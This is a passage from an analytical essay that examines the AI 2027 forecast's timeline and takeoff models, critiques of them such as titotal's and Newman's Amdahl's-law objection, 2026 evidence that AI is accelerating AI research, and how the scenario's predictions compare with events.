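FutureSearch's estimates are the most informative, because its forecasters used the same method and still got a date about five years later than Jurkovic's. Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that they broadly agreed about RE-Bench but disagreed about what would come after it. They disagreed most about feedback. Developers train coding models on problems where a test or a human rater can check the answer. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, producing examples or checking the results may take about as long, so training could be slow. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that an AI that had mastered long projects with clear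 feedback would have most of the skills it needed for vague ones.

Schwarz also doubted that anyone could predict how well an AI would handle a codebase of 500,000 lines from its work on a small one. He expected the cost of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while the others relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. Among the unlisted difficulties, he worried most about teamwork, because even on a well-defined project, a group of agents must decide who does which part and how to combine the results.

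These disagreements were about a technology that did not exist yet, and the data available in April 2025 could not settle them. But they show that the method alone did not lead to the 2027 date.

### Is superexponential growth justified?

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal, is the most detailed criticism. Lifland checked the text for factual errors before publication. The AI Futures Project later answered it point by point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for the mistakes the critique had exposed.

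Much of the dispute concerns the superexponential curve. "Superexponential" means only that growth is faster than exponential, and many curves fit that description. titotal objected that the forecasters had picked one without explaining the 10 per cent figure, and had given that figure no range of uncertainty although few inputs mattered more. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the chosen curve reaches infinity in less than four years. Beyond that point the formula gives meaningless results. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

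Another critic had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half of the runs used exponential growth and were sensitive to the lower starting horizon. The criticism therefore applies in full only to the superexponential runs. However, those runs largely determined the probability of arrival in the next few years, on which the case for 2027 depended.

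The AI Futures Project replied that the test was unfair. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a longer doubling time, so lowering the starting horizon should shift the whole curve to the right. In the illustrative calculation, an AI that starts at 15 seconds would need about seven and a half months for its first doubling and about 60 months to reach 167 hours, not 32. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but a doubling time measured today and a fixed rate at which doublings shorten still determine a date when the horizon becomes infinite.

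The forecasters had given several reasons for expecting superexponential growth. One was that METR's data showed faster doubling since 2024, but titotal thought the data could equally reflect a one-off boost or a new, steady pace. Another was that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. Against this, titotal argued that a beginner with a tutorial can often manage a week's job, while a year's job may need someone with years of experience, and that AIs have far fewer examples of long jobs to learn from. A footnote added that companies now release models sooner after training them. But titotal showed that if companies used to hold models back for longer, the older models are older than their release dates suggest, so progress has been slower than the graph implies. The forecasters withdrew that argument.

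The model may also count the same evidence twice. If AI tools were already speeding up research in 2024, that alone could explain the faster doublings, and the model includes that effect separately.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project conceded that its thinking had been underdeveloped and that the recent data were weak evidence. It now relied mainly on two conceptual arguments, and said it should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45 per cent.

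One argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially comes from METR's own report. If an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, it can do any task a person can, however long the task takes the person, so its time horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must first become faster than exponential. This conclusion depends on measuring tasks by human working time. By that measure, a thousand-year horizon means only that the AI can do what a person could do in a thousand years.

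The other argument is that very short tasks mostly test specialised knowledge, of which there are many unrelated kinds, while very long tasks mostly test planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An AI uses these skills repeatedly in any long project, so improving them should help with all long projects and make the later doublings come faster.

Both arguments seem reasonable, but they concern the curve's end point more than the timing of its bend. The forecast depends on how growth behaves between a time horizon of 15 minutes and the months or years that a superhuman coder needs. The authors thought it conceivable that growth would stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland tried to estimate the bend from his own experience of programming, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He estimated that each doubling would take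 about 7 per cent less time than the one before as tasks grew from a few hours to a few weeks, and about 30 per cent less as they grew from weeks to years. By his own intuition, the model's curve bent too sharply at short horizons and too gently at long ones. He acknowledged that this was weak evidence and that there was little else to go on.

### Does the model fit the past?

A forecasting model should give sensible results when run backwards. When titotal ran this one backwards, the multiplier fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down. The simulation also implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster.

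The cause was an error in the code. Lifland had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would give a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow by a constant percentage, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave 3.06. Research in the model therefore sped up too much, too early. The AI Futures Project found that correcting the error made the time-horizon model's median date nine months later.

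Speed-ups from AI tools also had a large effect in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. When titotal removed them from Lifland's version, the median arrival date shifted later by four years. The speed-ups also make the label "exponential" misleading, because horizons in the exponential runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time once AI starts to help with research. The authors added a qualification about this to the supplement.

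Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each advance takes more research effort than the last. That change added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon model. Lifland also allowed superexponential growth to begin at a longer horizon, whereas in the original version it began at once or never. titotal saw no reason for growth to become superexponential only later. The argument about planning skills is such a reason, but it came after the code change.

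Applying all the corrections from titotal and Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. The authors called this sort of revision normal in a young field, but it is large enough that arrival by the end of 2027 is no longer more likely than not.

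After the correction, the superexponential runs match METR's past measurements well. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was partly luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication. The exponential runs match the earliest measurements worse than before, which is expected because their doublings take 4.5 months, while the historical ones took seven.

titotal had a more general complaint as well. METR's graph had only eleven points, and the time-horizon model had about nine parameters. With so many adjustable numbers and so little data, a model can produce almost any future without contradicting the past. The authors answered that they would otherwise have to allow for the same factors by intuition, where nobody could inspect the reasoning. They also thought that a good or bad fit to so few noisy points should count for little. That is consistent, but it means the historical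 data offer little support for the superexponential curve.

### The published graph

*AI 2027* explains its 2027 date in an expandable box, which shows a graph of METR's measurements with a rising curve that extends them into the future. titotal discovered that neither of the forecast's two models had produced this curve. In the graph's caption, each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last, while the simulations used 10 per cent. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. The team had left them out because it thought their horizons, of a few seconds or less, were too short to be meaningful.

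The curve mattered because Alexander and Kokotajlo later compared new AI models with it. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest models were on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo said the new data seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction, though it was "way too early to call".

The AI Futures Project apologised and explained that the curve was a simplified illustration of progress in the story, with settings chosen so that it reached the superhuman coder at about the right date. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. The team later found a further bug that made the curve rise faster in 2025 than intended.

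The team defended the graph by noting that its curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Had the team plotted such a run, the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines. This seems right, and the team added that the results were mainly evidence about the speed of doubling, and only weak evidence about whether doublings were getting shorter. But a curve drawn to arrive in March 2027 cannot be evidence for that date, and readers could not tell from the graph how the team had drawn it.

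### How much did the benchmark contribute?

The benchmark half of "benchmarks and gaps" contributed very little to the calculation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores. Such a curve levels off at a ceiling, and early data rarely show where the ceiling is. titotal's best-fit curve had a ceiling close to the scores that AIs had already reached. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed a ceiling of about 2, well above the best human score, and reported that changing it made little difference, but they had tried only values near 2. With a ceiling of 1.4, no AI would ever reach the required 1.5.

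The simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster chose by judgement, not the fitted curve. The curve suggested a date between early 2026 and early 2027. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal at first criticised the supplement for omitting these ranges, then found them in a table and withdrew the criticism, but maintained that the text gave readers the wrong impression.

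The AI Futures Project defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement and clarified the wording. It said it "basically" agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and attributed the step to time pressure. The later model omits the step.

### Six stories from the same data

To show how weakly the measurements constrain the choice of curve, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The table shows when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland required.

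| Story about progress | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with speed-ups from AI tools | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues unchanged | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually, without ever reaching infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
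| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off soon | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. A related comparison may be more telling. A superexponential curve and the gradually accelerating one, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's data about equally well. By 2030 one of them gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

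The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog, but they disputed the lesson. In titotal's view, *AI 2027* had taken one narrow slice of the possibilities and failed to show why it was the right one. The authors thought that one plausible slice, described in detail, was still worth having and that other people should describe more.

Most of the dates are early, with five of the six curves reaching both requirements by 2035. As titotal pointed out, this is because those five all assume that current trends will continue and that METR's measure captures what a good programmer does. Someone who rejects those assumptions has no reason to accept any of the five curves.

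### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal did not object to people building rough models. The complaint was that the team had attached rough models to a gripping story and promoted both widely, and that some readers were making life decisions on the strength of them. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it. titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

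The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid making such forecasts. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. Someone who ignores AI when deciding is in effect assuming that AGI is far away, while someone who avoids all long commitments is assuming that it could be close. Even people with "extreme uncertainty" need numbers to guide their decisions, because spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years leads to different choices from giving some weight to the next five. The project wrote that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that it preferred a model combined with vibes to vibes alone.

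This is a good defence of building and publishing the model, but a weaker defence of how it was presented. titotal could find the faulty speed-up only because the code was public, and an intuitive forecast can't be checked in that way. But a reader who sees simulations, probability curves and five research supplements may reasonably assume that the dates come mostly from data. The authors maintained that they had never claimed the certainty of physics, but in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

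### Where did the year 2027 come from?

The critique also raised the question of how much the models influenced the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland later reconstructed the sequence of events as best they could remember. The team first set AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He had based it on arguments about how much AIs would gain from more training on long tasks, and on what he called a very crude version of the later benchmarks-and-gaps model. The team then developed the scenario and the supplements together for months, revising each in light of the other.

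The team had largely written the story by the time the finished models had helped push Kokotajlo's median back to 2028. He says that the team would have rewritten it if the models had made 2027 look implausible. The models served mostly as a sanity check, and other supplements influenced the story more. For example, the team took the scenario's figures for computing power directly from its compute forecast.

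The date did not come from the timeline models, so the errors in those models do not refute it. But the models were not an independent test of the date either, because the same small group chose the year and built the models, and many of the inputs were the group's own judgements. The closest thing to an outside check is the forecast by FutureSearch, which considered 2027 conceivable but put the median five or six years later.

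### How does the newer model work?

In December 2025 the team replaced both models with one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding. The team still extends METR's time-horizon trend and guesses which horizon would be enough. It no longer uses RE-Bench, and it has replaced the list of separate gaps with one optional allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work.

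The main change is in what raises the horizon. The 2025 models counted months of progress at the 2024 pace and then shortened them. The new model uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the training methods, so better methods count as extra computing power. The simulation starts in 2012 so that the team can compare it with the past, and it tracks computing power, human researchers and AI help each year. Progress can slow because growth in money, chips and staff slows, and because research has diminishing returns. AI help speeds progress up, but less at first than in the 2025 models. The AI Futures Project says the median for full coding automation moved about three to five years later mainly because of this better treatment of AI help, and less because of new evidence about AI's abilities.

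The model also separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The first stage depends on coding and ends with the automated coder. The second depends on research taste and ends when an AI matches the best human researcher. A third stage continues to superintelligence.

In 2025, Kokotajlo set the date by his own judgement and used the earlier models to check it. The new model's results conflicted with his sense that the automated coder could not be more than five years away. He mostly went with the model, although he does not trust it very much.

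The growth of time horizons still has a very large effect on the dates. It depends on the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which is how much effective compute each doubling needs compared with the one before. If the factor is 1, all doublings are equally hard and growth is exponential, while a factor below 1 makes each doubling easier than the last, so growth is superexponential. The April 2025 models fixed the factor at 0.9 for their superexponential runs. The team's median is now 0.92, and users of the model's website can choose their own value.

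Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value. *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue (2026)* describes a later version that combines three methods of dating the automated coder, and each author decides how much weight to give each method.

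Kwa also built an alternative model with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons. He estimated how much of AI research AIs could already do, and assumed that this share would rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grew. He left out superexponential growth in horizons and kept the share below 100 per cent. The median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research was still 2032, which suggests that a date in the early 2030s does not require the superexponential curve. This evidence is limited because METR describes the inputs as educated guesses, partly taken from other forecasting models, and the work took only about 15 hours. In Kwa's model, the date depends most on how quickly better AI leads to more automated work and how fast further software improvements become harder to find.

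## Could automated AI research bring superintelligence within a year?

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes nine months after the superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) take the superhuman coder's arrival date as given and estimate how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Their median estimate is about a year. They assume that the computing power used to train later systems doesn't increase, so all the improvement has to come from better software.

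### A century of research in about a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland place two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A superhuman coder writes and runs experiments, but people still choose them. The first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human researcher thirty times faster, with thirty copies for every researcher the company employs. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice as large as that person's lead over the company's typical researcher. Superintelligence means a comparable lead in every cognitive task.

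For each step, they estimated how long people would need without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work. The table gives their median estimates.

| Milestone reached | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
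| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The multiplier compares the research speed of a company that uses AI with that of the same company working without any AI newer than 2024. At a multiplier of 250, the company with AI does in a week what would take almost five years without it. The baseline is the pace people could manage at that stage, after the easier discoveries have been made, so a multiplier of 250 does not mean progress 250 times as fast as today's.

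The multiplier excludes growth in computing power because AI research speeds it up much less. A company can use a better training method almost at once, but a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

The forecast for the 19-year step is shorter than the roughly nine months given by dividing 19 years by the starting multiplier of 25, because the multiplier keeps rising during the step. If a step would take people T years, and the multiplier grows from a to b by a constant percentage for each equal share of the work, the step takes (T ÷ a) × (1 − a/b) ÷ ln(b/a) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the 19-year step, this is 0.76 × 0.9 ÷ 2.3, or 0.3 years. The forecast for all three steps is about ten months, for research that would take people 118 years.

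Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation samples from wide ranges for how long the research would take humans, and its median date for superintelligence is April 2028. Its 80 per cent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so "within a year" is the central estimate in a very wide forecast.

### Where the inputs came from

The four-year figure combines several guesses about what a superhuman coder might still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected people to need about two years if engineers only had to build new training exercises, and about five if the exercises took much more computing power or if closing the gap required a scientific advance.

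The 19 years follow from a rule of diminishing returns, under which each doubling of all the research ever done improves an AI's ability by the same factor. The estimate assumes that automating the company's median researcher would take ten years of research at the 2025 rate and that matching the best researcher would take five more, so total research grows by half, from 10 years to 15. By definition, the gap between the best researcher and a superintelligent one is twice the gap between the median and the best. Total research therefore has to grow by half twice more, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If matching the best researcher took ten extra years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years.

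They estimated the 95 years in a similar way, with an 80 per cent range of 2.4 to a million years. Here they also assumed that an AI with superhuman research skills would quickly become superhuman at everything else. Lifland later conceded that the team had not justified this assumption thoroughly because it "didn't get around to it".

The multipliers are also mostly judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that coding about a hundred times faster would make research only about five times faster, because of delays elsewhere in the work. To estimate the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher, they first multiplied all the gains they could think of and got 417, which they rejected as too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24.

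One of those methods begins with researchers who work thirty times as fast on the same computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would speed up research only sevenfold, based on informal polls about how much a shortage of computing power would slow people's work. They then allowed for extra copies and assumed every copy was as good as the company's best researcher. Their estimate of how much better the best researchers are came partly from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That survey also supports the multiplier of 250. FutureSearch's forecasters expected the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher to take a year, compared with four months in the main forecast.

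### Does Amdahl's law rule out the large multipliers?

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job left at its old speed limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 5 per cent of the work takes as long as before, the job can go at most 20 times faster, even if the rest takes no time. A 250-fold speed-up requires that at most 0.4 per cent of the work stay at the old speed, and a 2,000-fold speed-up requires at most 0.05 per cent. Capping the multiplier at 20 in the ten-month calculation above would stretch takeoff to about six years.

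In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objected that some parts of AI research will be harder to automate than others. The work includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the argument. They reasoned that even if coding took half of researchers' time and AI did nothing to shorten it, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the pace of research, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Newman accepted that choosing better experiments could help, but he expected AI to develop this skill late and doubted that it could make up for every slow task.

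Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the objection misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best human at the whole job, including any task that would otherwise hold it up, so the company never has to wait for a person. Newman had imagined that AI would be little help with 10 of 200 activities. Those ten made up 1 per cent of the work, which capped the speed-up at 100 times. Greenblatt answered that AIs only as good as people at those ten activities would still do them thirty times faster, which raises the cap to 3,000 times.

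Newman agreed that he had misunderstood the milestones. He now questioned how long it would take to build an AI with no serious weak spots. Greenblatt thought such an AI would probably have to compete with the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. That is a reason to distrust the four-year estimate, but by the formula above, tripling it to twelve years would add only about ten months to takeoff.

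Greenblatt's reply does not support the fivefold multiplier for the superhuman coder, because people would still choose the experiments at that stage. In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that automating 80 per cent of an engineer's work would not be nearly enough for a fivefold speed-up. Under Amdahl's law, it would give exactly that speed-up if engineering were the whole job and the automated part took no time, but progress also depends on data and computing power.

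### The shortage of computing power

Greenblatt conceded that limits on computing power "could be very important here", and this seems the stronger objection. He compared AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no computing power. He expected a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, to make progress more than a thousand times as fast. But AI researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and however fast they think, their chips limit how quickly they can do that.

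The size of the multiplier then depends on how much more an AI could learn from the same chips. Greenblatt guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as well as the median one, so an AI two such gaps above the best employee might use it a hundred times as well. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the gap in research judgement was estimated at a factor of 3.25, and two such gaps multiply to only about ten. Both calculations assume that the gains continue well beyond the human range, where there is no data. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the estimates of how long humans would take were somewhat too long. He expected a somewhat slower takeoff overall, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

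Newman's essay gives one combination of improvements that would produce a 2,500-fold speed-up. The AI would have to choose experiments ten times as well as people do, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would waste half of them, and need only a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Newman also doubts that a company could develop an AI superhuman at everything without trying it in the world. Waymo, for example, discovered that its driverless cars honked at one another only after parking many of them overnight beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco.

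In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander answers that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. Those gains show that researchers can get more out of a given chip, but they came while the supply of chips was growing quickly, so they are weak evidence about a takeoff on a fixed supply.

### Is AI speeding up AI research now?

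Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. However, more code does not necessarily mean faster research.

Experiments on individual developers have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that recent models speed up software developers, whereas early-2025 models had slowed experienced ones down. It no longer considered its randomised trials reliable, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help.

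Anthropic has also estimated how much its own progress has sped up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was at least 1.5 times in its technical report on the model Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one on Haiku 5.5.

The newest evidence comes from a METR report of 5 November 2026, based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is higher than the figure for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted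 for about 80 per cent of it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The 1.9 figure measures overall progress, so it is not the same as *AI 2027*'s multiplier. If AI caused 80 per cent of the gain, it made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, the multiplier would be roughly 2.4. Anthropic's engineers were adding code at eight times the old rate, so progress sped up much less than coding did, which is consistent with both Newman's view and *AI 2027*.

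Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own reservations. METR thought the true speed-up could be a factor of 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

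Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give other developers a roadmap. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The report is still good evidence that AI was speeding up research at one leading company, though mostly as an assistant to people. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if AIs did all of the research.

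### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

The pace could double once and then hold steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable of finding further improvements, but those improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if algorithms that are 1 per cent better lead to improvements arriving more than 1 per cent faster. Suppose, for illustration, that improvements would arrive only 0.4 per cent faster if AI's help stayed constant. More capable AI would then have to add more than 0.6 percentage points.

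The economists applied this condition to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They found that to meet it, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated the gain since coding agents appeared at 9 per cent per point, though the figure seemed to be rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026) in July, had called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

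Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. The public data therefore leave plenty of room for disagreement. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report, which included unreleased models, has weakened his claim about the pace of progress, but not his argument that each further gain in capability should speed up research by less.

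The same article quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who takes the opposing view and compares AI research to mathematics. He says that in about three years AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions. But Greenblatt had used mathematics as his example because it doesn't require experiments on scarce chips, so success there is limited evidence about AI research.

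Even a loop strong enough to sustain itself for a while might not lead to superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at most double that efficiency, and progress then depends on the parts that AI has not improved. AI might also become very good at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other work, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a business plan is good.

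None of the 2026 measurements tests the large multipliers directly, because they come from a period when people still directed the research and companies kept adding chips. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times during the review and was not confident. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AIs that do research. They found no public data on the last of these.

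## How does AI 2027 compare with events, and how have its authors' dates moved?

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote AI 2027, published the comparison in February 2026, ten months after the scenario. They express the result as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. At 0.65, a development that takes twelve months in the scenario takes about eighteen and a half in reality.

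They estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 0.65 times the pace in AI 2027, or between 0.58 and 0.66 depending on how they combined the categories. Across individual predictions, the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84, but they considered these figures a worse indicator of the overall pace. They thought most of the non-numerical predictions were on pace. In July 2026 they added a note saying that a preliminary analysis of newer data suggested a pace of about 0.75.

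| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| 80 per cent time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | Growing during the year | Behind |
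| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

AI 2027 predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise 13 points from 72 per cent, but they rose 2.5. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, expecting 88 per cent by the end of the year, when the best score was 81.

The two time-horizon figures compare actual growth with different curves. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and this is the fairer test of the model. They grew only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve on the team's published graph, which is the fairer comparison for judging what the team showed the public.

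The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up research, on which the intelligence explosion depends. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI tools were helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the one they had originally used for the start of the story. They guessed that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little about training.

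### Have outsiders graded it?

The authors chose the measures, estimated several of the results themselves and decided how to combine them. They published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can check the work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. The calculation no longer included the older predictions, such as the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. Some of the increase since February may therefore come from the change in method.

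Outside gradings are less thorough. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario came out in early April, so events had taken nearly six months to cover nearly five months of the story, roughly 0.8 times the predicted pace. The post acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

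The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which do not directly measure what AI can do in the real world. By the authors' own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The blog was interpreting the authors' numbers, not making an independent measurement, but it identified the main weakness of a single average, which counts a company's valuation as evidence of how close the intelligence explosion is.

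FutureSearch, which had supplied the later of the April 2025 timeline forecasts, reviewed the evidence six months later. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, it found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on coding agents to speed up its own research, while the other companies prioritized consumer products. In AI 2027, the leading company puts AI research first, so this finding was evidence against a takeoff in 2027.

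### The 2026 chapters

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue for the whole of 2026. Companies and newspapers usually quote annualised run rates instead, which multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve. A fast-growing company can pass a $35 billion run rate during the year and still take in less than that over the full year. For example, a company that began 2026 at OpenAI's run rate of $20 billion and grew by a steady percentage each month would need a run rate of about $56 billion by December to take in $35 billion over the year. One of the graders, replying to Second Thoughts, wrote that the leading companies' revenue had by then overtaken the scenario's prediction.

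The scenario's dashboard puts global AI capital expenditure in 2026 at $1 trillion, but this figure is not directly comparable with a company's announced budget for a single year. *AI 2027* defines it as the cost of owning all the computing power in use, including chips from earlier years, whereas some of the spending in a company's budget pays for data centres that have not opened yet.

The authors thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but called the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members were not China experts but thought they would probably have heard if China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story. Some of the background in that chapter was closer to events. The story puts Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and an analysis using the Epoch Capabilities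 Index found a gap of about seven months. The team also still considered 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power.

The security prediction was too optimistic. AI 2027 has OpenBrain able to keep out organised cybercriminals and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, a standard the RAND Corporation calls security level 3. The authors did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached it, because neither was yet secure against AI agents, though they accepted that the companies might protect their model weights better than their other systems. Weaker security makes the scenario's later theft of Agent-2 easier to believe, since the theft requires a company that a capable attacker can break into.

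The authors said their largest error was in forecasting public concern about AI. They had predicted that a particular survey result would rise, but it did not, and they now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey.

Their August grading stopped before the chapter on late 2026. That chapter predicts a 30 per cent rise in the stock market and a protest in Washington, both of which will be easy to check. Its prediction of "turmoil" among junior programmers will be harder to check, because the story doesn't specify what unemployment rate or number of lost jobs would count as turmoil.

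### What do time horizons measure now?

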